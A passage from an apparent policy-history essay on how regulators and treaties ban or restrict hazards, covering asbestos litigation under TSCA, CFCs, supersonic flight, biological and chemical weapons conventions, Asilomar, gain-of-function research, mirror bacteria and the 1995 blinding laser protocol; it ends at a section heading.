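In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges objected that the EPA had compared only two cases, no further regulation and no asbestos manufacture at all, though they didn't dispute that asbestos was toxic. The EPA had considered five versions of a ban, but these differed only in their dates. The court said the EPA should have started with the mildest measure and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits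 of each. A ban was lawful only if nothing milder would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The EPA hadn't done those calculations because it believed that no exposure to asbestos was free of risk. That would have been enough for a ban under the Delaney clause, but not under this law, because Congress had asked for protection from "unreasonable" risk and so had accepted that some risk would remain.

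The court also found that banning some products would cost far too much for the lives it would save. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at a cost of $43–76 million per life. The EPA replied that the ban would save more lives after 2000, when its calculations ended, but the court refused to let uncounted lives justify such a large cost. The EPA was partly to blame for this, because asbestos diseases often take decades to appear and a 13-year calculation was bound to miss most of them.

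Some of the products had no substitutes yet. The EPA argued that a ban would encourage companies to invent them, and that companies could apply for waivers if they failed. The judges agreed that bans can encourage invention, but said that the EPA needed a stronger case for banning a product with no substitute, and that a waiver put the burden of proof on the company. They also faulted the agency for refusing to consider the dangers of the substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer.

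The ruling left so much unclear that the EPA had to ask the court which parts of its ban were still in force (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). The ban survived for new uses of asbestos and for products that companies had already stopped making. Rothschild (2024) writes that the EPA never again tried to use the old law to prohibit a chemical. The agency could in theory have done the extra analysis, but it evidently didn't think another attempt was worthwhile after spending ten years preparing a case on one of the world's best-documented carcinogens and losing.

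In 2016 Congress removed the law's "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The agency must still consider costs when it chooses a remedy, and it must consider whether feasible alternatives will be available before it bans a use.

In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. It gave eight plants that used asbestos to make chlorine between five and twelve years to convert to asbestos-free methods. Industry groups sued because they thought the ban went too far, and a union and health groups sued because they thought it didn't go far enough. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped the idea the next month, according to *Asbestos Ban Under Fire* (Gelman, 2025).

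The case went to the court that had overturned the first ban, and some of the arguments resembled those in the earlier case. The American Chemistry Council (2026) contended that the EPA hadn't considered any real alternative to a ban. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the groups that sued, the government's lawyer told the judges that if the agency couldn't ban asbestos, it was hard to see when it could ban anything. But the judges mostly wanted to know whether any of the challengers had the right to sue, according to *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (Borst, 2026).

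In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), issued on November 19, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the 2024 asbestos ban because no challenger had shown the kind of injury that the Constitution requires. The ban therefore stands as written. According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, it is the first asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act to survive an appeal, although it doesn't deal with the asbestos already in buildings.

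The court didn't decide whether the EPA's reasons for the ban were good enough, and another case suggests that the agency shouldn't be too confident. As of early 2026 no court had ruled on a rule made through the process that Congress set up in 2016, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*. On September 15 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court also threw out the finding of unreasonable risk on which the rule rested. The rule was less sweeping than a total ban, since it prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The asbestos ban may have survived only because the wrong people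 challenged it or they brought the wrong evidence of injury.

### The ozone layer

The EPA's argument that a ban would lead companies to develop substitutes worked much better for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because other propellants and pump sprays already existed.

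Refrigeration was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market. Governments created one the next year with the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. They acted while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, discovered two years earlier.

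The treaty started as a limit and became a ban as the evidence and the substitutes improved. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Members can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list without each country ratifying the change. Developing countries got an extra ten years, and from 1990 a fund paid for them to convert their factories. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave countries a reason to join. Every country has now joined.

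After a phase-out date, a government could ask for an essential-use exemption. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that no acceptable alternative was technically and economically feasible. It also had to show that existing or recycled stocks couldn't meet the need. The main beneficiaries were people with asthma, whose inhalers used CFCs. Members approved specific tonnages for limited periods and ended the exemptions as companies developed other inhalers. As with the asbestos waiver that the Fifth Circuit criticized, the burden of proof was on whoever wanted to keep using the chemical.

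The protocol's results are unusually easy to measure. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally set out to eliminate. In the protocol's 2022 assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Atmospheric measurements can also reveal violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

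The substitutes caused new problems, as the judges in the asbestos case had feared asbestos substitutes might. Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed to phase those down as well. The switch was still worth making, because CFCs also warm the climate, most of them more strongly than the chemicals that replaced them.

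### Supersonic flight over land

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States since 1973, and is now trying to replace the ban with a noise limit. The ban was meant to prevent sonic booms, which people hear when shock waves from a supersonic aircraft reach the ground. In 1964 the government subjected Oklahoma City to more than a thousand booms over six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't learn to live with them.

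A noise limit would have addressed the nuisance directly, but researchers in 1973 couldn't say how loud a boom people would accept, and the technology for measuring and controlling booms was poor, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Regulators could easily check an aircraft's speed, so they limited that instead. They expected that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and let companies apply for special authorization to test the idea.

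One way to keep a sonic boom from reaching the ground is to fly only slightly faster than sound in the right weather. Sound travels faster in warm air near the ground than in the cold air higher up, so the shock waves can bend upwards before they reach the surface. Boom Supersonic, an American company, did this with a small test aircraft in early 2025. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and set a noise standard instead.

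The FAA published its proposal on June 30, 2026. Under it, an airline could fly at any speed if it showed, by measurement or modelling, that its booms wouldn't exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure at the ground. Concorde's booms reached about 1.9 pounds. Once the FAA had accepted the evidence, the airline wouldn't need permission for each flight. The FAA expects the change to save about $2.4 million in paperwork, but says it can't estimate what keeping the booms quiet will cost.

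The proposal hasn't yet changed what airlines may do. In August 2026 supersonic flights still needed special authorization, which the FAA grants only for research and testing (DLA Piper, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that public comments closed on August 17 and that Congress was considering a bill on the subject. Environmental and anti-noise groups had signalled they would object, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). Airlines will also need rules on take-off and landing noise before they can sell tickets. The president's order gives the FAA until June 2027 to finish its noise standards.

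## 1969 to 2026: biological and chemical weapons banned, genetic engineering permitted

A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on March 26, 1975. Four weeks before it took effect, biologists who had just learned to join genes from different species met in California and agreed on safety rules for continuing their work. Biological weapons and genetic research relied on much of the same knowledge and equipment, so lawmakers could not ban the weapons and permit the research by listing forbidden objects.

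### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

President Nixon announced on November 25, 1969 that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill, and confine its work to defence. He said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*).

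Military planners also had little use for biological weapons. Infected soldiers can keep fighting for days before they fall ill, the weather can ruin an attack, and a contagious disease may spread to the side that released it. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an enemy from using biological ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep some capability. They had a reasonable argument, since trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an attack from the air could cause casualties across a very large area.

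The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied the White House, saw that potential as a reason to stop. He argued that a country with a nuclear arsenal gained little from a cheap weapon of mass destruction and had much to lose if poorer countries copied it. A British official made a similar point in a letter to Meselson that October. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) didn't expect the superpowers to use germs on each other, because they had "far more effective ways of committing suicide", and was more worried that countries without nuclear weapons would take an interest in a "poor man's bomb".

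Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. His secret order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept them to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The United States promised only not to use them first, and the promise left out tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. Military usefulness explains the difference between the two decisions better than cruelty does, since nerve gas is about as cruel as anthrax. The Soviet Union had a large chemical arsenal, and generals on both sides could imagine using gas on a battlefield.

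The order still allowed defensive researchers to study offensive techniques where they needed to know what to defend against. It also did not cover toxins, poisons that are made by living things but can't reproduce. Nixon renounced those too in February 1970.

### A ban defined by purpose

Britain had proposed a treaty the previous summer. Fred Mulley, the minister in charge, wanted to deal with biological weapons first because he thought agreement on chemical ones would take longer, according to Hansard (1969). The Soviet Union and many other countries preferred to ban both together.

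Laboratories grow dangerous microbes to make vaccines and diagnose patients, so a ban on the microbes themselves would have outlawed much of public health. The British draft of July 10, 1969, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces, instead forbade microbes "of types and in quantities that have no independent peaceful justification". The modern purpose test comes from this wording, which allowed microbes only if a peaceful purpose justified both the type and the quantity. The gas declaration of 1899 had also used purpose, but only to describe the one kind of projectile it banned.

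The final Biological Weapons Convention kept this idea. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that lack a justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Doctors, for example, use tiny amounts of botulinum toxin to treat muscle disorders and smooth wrinkles. A clinic's supply is lawful, but a government with far more than its patients could need would have to explain why, because the quantity is evidence of the purpose. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver microbes or toxins.

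The Biological Weapons Convention covers microbes and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it did not need amending when genetic engineering arrived. Tuzmukhamedov's legal note for the United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, records that no member had proposed an amendment by 2021.

The final treaty left out two parts of the British draft. One banned research aimed at producing the banned weapons, but the treaty doesn't mention research at all. The other expressly banned using the weapons. According to Hansard (1971), the agreed text came directly from a Soviet redraft, and Britain spent most of its effort that year trying to make it cover use. The treaty's members later agreed that any use would violate it anyway, since nobody can use a weapon without first having it.

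The defensive exception has remained disputed. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could make germs, to understand the threat. Officials said the work was lawful because its purpose was defensive. Some arms control experts thought that at least the bomb broke the treaty, and that Washington would never have accepted the same excuse from Moscow.

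### No inspectors

The convention had no inspectors. Mulley told the House of Commons that no inspection could guarantee that nobody was making the weapons illicitly. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office admitted to Meselson that even investigators following up a specific complaint might arrive after the evidence had gone, but it preferred an unverified ban to none. Britain hoped that impartial investigations of actual attacks, which no country could veto in the UN Security Council, would be enough of a deterrent.

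The final text also dropped that safeguard. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty, became one of its three official depositaries, and at about the same time greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971 and attributes it partly to ambitious biologists. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and its leaders found that the surest way to get money for genetic engineering was to offer the armed forces better weapons. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the programme used five military sites and nearly 50 other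 institutes and factories, many of them under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug company.

In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign implying that it had a secret germ weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, suggests that this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped. Without inspections, neither side had a good way to correct the other's mistaken beliefs.

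In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials were suspicious, but some prominent Western scientists, including Meselson, found the explanation plausible. Defectors revealed the size of the programme in 1989 and 1992. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had broken the treaty and ordered it to stop, and Meselson's own team later traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the plant. Under President Putin, officials have gone back to saying that all the work was defensive.

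Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2025) recounts that government experts studied possible verification methods in the early 1990s, and that a special conference in September 1994 agreed on a mandate to negotiate stronger measures. The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Both concerns were reasonable. A country could evade inspectors, for example, by hiding a starter culture in a freezer and growing a new stock after they left. But regular visits would at least have made it harder to run a weapons programme the size of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat.

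The convention's 189 members (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*) are still discussing how to strengthen it. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures should cover threats to agriculture and equipment, and risks involving AI, as well as attacks on people. The complaints procedure has been little help. When Russia used it in 2022 to accuse the United States of military biological work in Ukraine, only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

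Britain's preference for an unverified ban still looks defensible, since the alternative in 1972 was no treaty. The treaty plainly failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most, and it may have encouraged others to relax. But few countries appear to have built germ weapons, and none defends having them. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for pressing Yeltsin to shut the programme down. The case for Britain's choice does, however, depend on most armies having already found germ weapons unattractive.

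### Chemical weapons and the inspectors' list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, filled most of these gaps. It bans developing, making, keeping, transferring and using chemical weapons, and it set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check that countries comply. The convention also defines weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against such chemicals, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

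Inspectors can't check the intended use of every chemical, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals to monitor. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and limits each country to one tonne in total for research, medical and protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. Governments must declare plants that handle more than set amounts, and the OPCW inspects a selection of them. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another country, though none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

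The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans weapons made from chemicals that aren't on its lists, so a chemist can't get around it by inventing a new compound. Chlorine isn't listed, because towns use it to clean drinking water, but dropping it on people is still a violation.

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which the Chemical Weapons Convention required them to destroy by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, by which point inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stock. A Hoover Institution essay comparing weapons bans attributes the treaty's strength to this physical oversight and to a powerful taboo. Support from American chemical manufacturers also helped, whereas drug companies resisted similar inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared for their trade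 secrets.

A member may not declare all its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had attacked towns with sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

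Russia's declared stock was gone by 2018. That year, according to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, England. The American government has also accused Iran and Myanmar of failing to keep their commitments (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). In February 2026 several European governments concluded that poison had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison two years earlier. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours tough sanctions, urged OPCW members to seek inspections of suspect Russian sites and to suspend Russia's vote if it refused them.

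Inspections therefore worked very well on the large arsenals that armies had built for a major war, but much less well on small amounts meant for assassination. They would have the same problem with biological weapons, because a small amount is enough to start with.

### Asilomar and the American guidelines

In 1971 the Stanford biologist Paul Berg planned to insert genes from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 other scientists had made joining DNA from different organisms fairly easy, so one scientist's caution was no longer enough to prevent such experiments.

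In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as those that might spread resistance to antibiotics or the genes of tumour viruses. They wanted the pause to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. The pause had no legal force, but there is no record of anyone breaking it. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, most of the leading researchers knew each other, and they expected the pause to be short.

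About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments. Several opposed any rules. Others couldn't see how to rank dangers that nobody had observed. On the third evening, lawyers explained that universities and scientists might have to pay for any harm their experiments caused, which seems to have made those present take the question of rules more seriously.

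The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Work that seemed harmless would need ordinary good practice, and riskier work would need sealed cabinets, filtered air or a specially built laboratory. They also adopted a newer precaution, biological containment, which meant using bacteria so weakened that any that escaped the laboratory would probably die. The group recommended postponing a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any available precautions.

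The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into formal guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and specified the combination required for each type of experiment. They also banned six types of experiment, including deliberately releasing engineered organisms into the environment. Universities had to set up safety committees, and a national committee advised on hard cases. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants. Companies without federal money were free to ignore the rules, though most said they would comply.

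Many outsiders thought this was too lenient. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT in the summer of 1976 and asked a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field, to study the matter. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the work with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research nationally, but none passed.

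Meanwhile, new evidence made the experiments look safer. In 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH researchers then tested the kind of risk that had worried Berg. They put the genes of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. They did the work in a high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the centre of the American germ weapons programme until Nixon ended it.

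The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed little or no special approval. It also replaced most of the outright bans with case-by-case review. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists settled much of the risk question in closed meetings, that the evidence about one weakened strain didn't justify every relaxation that followed, and that competition from foreign laboratories and new biotechnology firms pushed the NIH to loosen its rules. The timing partly supports her. But laboratories have since done an enormous number of genetic engineering experiments without the kind of epidemic people feared in 1974, so the NIH was at least mostly right about the risk.

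Mitigation was credible in this case for fairly specific reasons. If a sealed cabinet failed, the bacteria's weakness gave a second layer of protection that didn't depend on people behaving well. The NIH could test the main fears cheaply, and it controlled the funding. It started with strict rules, before there was an industry to fight them, and loosened them as results came in. The rules governed laboratories and organisms rather than ideas, which fits Vermeer's finding that effective regimes rely mainly on controlling physical things.

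None of this addressed people who wanted to cause harm. The organizers at Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a weapons programme that used the same techniques.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Containment had seemed adequate because the bacteria were weak and any harm was expected to be accidental. In some later experiments, researchers deliberately made dangerous viruses more dangerous, usually to learn which natural changes in a virus could start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, reported versions of a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

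In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused federal funding for research that might make influenza or two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious. Privately funded laboratories could lawfully continue this research.

Experts disagreed enormously about the danger. In *mBio* in 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory working on contagious new flu strains would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Their lower estimate was 2,000 expected deaths for each year of work, equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 20 million people, and their upper estimate was 1.4 million. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch experiments, replied that with his laboratory's precautions an outbreak should occur less than once in tens of billions of years. The NIH had used mice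 to settle a safety question in the 1970s, but nobody could settle this one by experiment. Critics also argued that safer methods could answer most of the same questions, but the flu researchers disagreed.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review system. Before the health department funded a project likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, a panel had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work equally well. Few projects reached the panel, which had reviewed only three by the start of 2023. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the department hadn't made clear how likely a dangerous result had to be before a project needed review.

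A policy covering more pathogens and more funders was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also called for a plan to deal with research that the government doesn't fund, which earlier policies had barely covered.

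Its definition proved hard to apply. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that July, including some on tuberculosis, which few people had in mind when they argued about engineered pandemics. The White House then missed its early September deadline for the new policy, so laboratories had to work under a ban with unclear boundaries and no clear end date.

Officials find this category so difficult because the research policies require a prediction of what an experiment will produce, and the scientist best able to make that prediction usually wants funding for the experiment. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the test is why somebody has a microbe, which evidence can sometimes show.

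### Mirror-image bacteria

The newest proposal for a biological ban concerns mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each of its main building blocks. Mirror bacteria would be made from the opposite forms. Some scientists had hoped to build them eventually, but in December 2024, 38 researchers, several of whom had worked towards that goal, warned in *Science* against creating them.

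They feared that immune systems and natural predators would largely fail to recognize mirror bacteria, which might then infect people, animals and plants and spread uncontrollably. They thought building one was at least a decade away. Unless compelling evidence shows that the bacteria would be safe, they said, scientists shouldn't make them and funders shouldn't pay for the attempt.

That is intentionally stricter than the Asilomar rules. Their second line of protection was to use bacteria that would die if they escaped. The scientists doubted that anyone could be confident that escaped mirror bacteria would die, or that safeguards would survive deliberate misuse. Testing the danger directly would require making the bacteria first.

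Society would also lose relatively little from the ban. Mirror-image molecules may make longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of these molecules without a mirror organism. A mirror bacterium is also far easier to define than dangerous gain-of-function research, since its molecules either have the mirror-image form or don't.

It is harder to decide how early to stop, because some of the steps towards a mirror cell would be useful to medicine in their own right. Chemists who work on these steps worry that a broad ban would lose those benefits for the sake of preventing a remote danger. Other critics think that mirror bacteria would struggle to find food, because most of the molecules they encountered would have the opposite handedness. The *Science* paper concludes that some could probably live on nutrients that have no handedness.

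In 2025 a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror bacteria, and scientists discussed them at a meeting at Asilomar marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Like the 1974 letter, these appeals rely on scientists and funders to hold back voluntarily. The 1974 pause had to last only seven months, but this one would have to last until someone could show that mirror bacteria were safe, while the tools for making them got cheaper.

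## 1986 to 1999: blinding lasers banned before use, land mines after

In October 1995, governments adopted a treaty banning lasers designed to blind people. It is the nearest precedent for banning something that hardly exists, as scientists have proposed for mirror bacteria. Governments had called the conference where they adopted it to deal with land mines, which armies had already laid by the million, but it ended without an agreement on mines.

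### From science fiction to a draft treaty

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later began using them to guide bombs and missiles. Even a fairly weak laser can ruin an eye, because the eye focuses the beam onto the retina and makes it about 100,000 times more intense.

Sweden raised the danger of blinding lasers at Red Cross meetings in the mid-1970s but found little support, according to Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross, which governments attend, to note that using lasers to blind soldiers might already be illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. A few governments with an interest in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought them science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*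 (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by a Red Cross lawyer who worked on the ban. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The second covered the physics and medicine. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban kept saying that being blinded was better than being killed. At the fourth, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether blinding soldiers was already illegal, but a large majority wanted a specific rule against it. They suggested adding one to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that countries can extend by adopting separate protocols.

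The ICRC still had trouble persuading governments. Many officials agreed that war should spare civilians but struggled to accept limits on what armies could do to soldiers. Blinding lasers could be aimed precisely and wouldn't kill, so two of the usual objections to a weapon didn't apply.

In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the 1980 convention because of the outcry over land mines. The agenda left room for other issues only because Sweden kept pressing for it. At a preparatory meeting in August 1994, Sweden proposed a ban on using lasers against people "with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight". The ICRC proposed a broader ban on blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon.

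The next month the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Nobody had a comparable picture of laser victims. Medical associations, veterans' groups and organizations for the blind joined the campaign. By January 1995, 25 governments supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its opposition might have been enough to stop the protocol, since the conference was likely to require consensus.

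### The weapons go on sale

In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. The company said in its sales leaflet that the device could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Norinco claimed a range of two to three kilometres against the naked eye, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The device weighed about 73 pounds with its tripod.

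The US Army was about to buy a lighter laser, the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System. Its official purpose was to disrupt enemy optical equipment, but it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet.

This news discouraged campaigners but also helped them, because officials could no longer dismiss the weapons as a distant prospect. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, five of them active. The report, the press coverage and further approaches by the ICRC prompted a high-level Pentagon review. Three members of Congress, led by Senator Patrick Leahy, had been pressing the administration since December, and by the end of July 51 members had signed a letter supporting a ban.

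The Army nevertheless signed a $16.8 million contract on August 31 for 50 of the rifle-mounted lasers and 25 training versions. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had chosen those words to protect the Army's new laser, but the Pentagon cancelled the laser on October 5.

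Delegates in Vienna settled the treaty's text that same day. The conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, usually called Protocol IV, on October 13, 1995, and it took effect on July 30, 1998, after 20 countries had ratified it. Doswald-Beck calls it the first ban on a weapon before its use in battle since 1868. That overlooks the 1899 ban on gas shells, although that ban is not an encouraging precedent.

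### The four articles

Article 1 forbids using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only purpose in combat or one of several. It covers only damage to "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

The text spells out what "specifically designed" means because three delegations understood the phrase differently. The Americans thought it included weapons for which blinding was one function among several, the French thought it meant "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded them to write the American reading into the article, which avoided the gap left by the "sole object" test in the 1899 gas declaration.

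The article also forbids countries to transfer the weapons to anyone. Austria had argued that a member might otherwise supply them to a country outside the treaty. Ten governments wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. A country can therefore develop, make and store blinding lasers without breaking the protocol.

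Article 2 was the hardest to agree on. The draft would have forbidden soldiers to use any laser, including one built for another purpose, to blind people permanently as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Britain said it would have to restrict its use of lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that governments should worry more about the victims. The final version requires states, rather than individual soldiers, to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people with any laser system, including by training their forces.

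Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Delegates added the second phrase late in the talks, apparently to win support for Article 2. The phrase is hard to apply to binoculars, because a laser aimed at them passes through the lenses and burns the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such an injury incidental. Peters (1996), who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, agrees in *Blinding Laser Weapons* but regards the phrase as a significant loophole.

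Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight that is seriously disabling. It sets the threshold at vision worse than 20/200, meaning that a person can't see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. The United States had proposed 20/400. John Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, told delegates that neither figure was suitable. Such scales measure blur, as from a cataract, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could tell whether anyone had violated the protocol, and one said its weapons designers needed it too. Vision is tested with both eyes together, so a soldier who is blinded in one eye but keeps good sight in the other falls outside the definition.

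Mines Action Canada says that narrowing the text brought in the major military powers. They kept their rangefinders and target designators, which make other weapons more accurate. They also kept dazzlers, which are meant to blind people only temporarily, and lasers powerful enough to burn through a boat or a person. The European Parliament welcomed the protocol that November but regretted its loopholes.

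On November 1, less than three weeks after the vote, the US Army asserted in a legal memorandum that governments had not agreed that blinding an individual soldier was illegal, which implied that the protocol prohibited only mass blinding. Leahy and Representative Lane Evans complained that this reading made the ban meaningless. In May 1996 Perry rejected the Army's reading and said he did not intend to spend money developing weapons that American forces couldn't use.

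### Cruelty or low military value?

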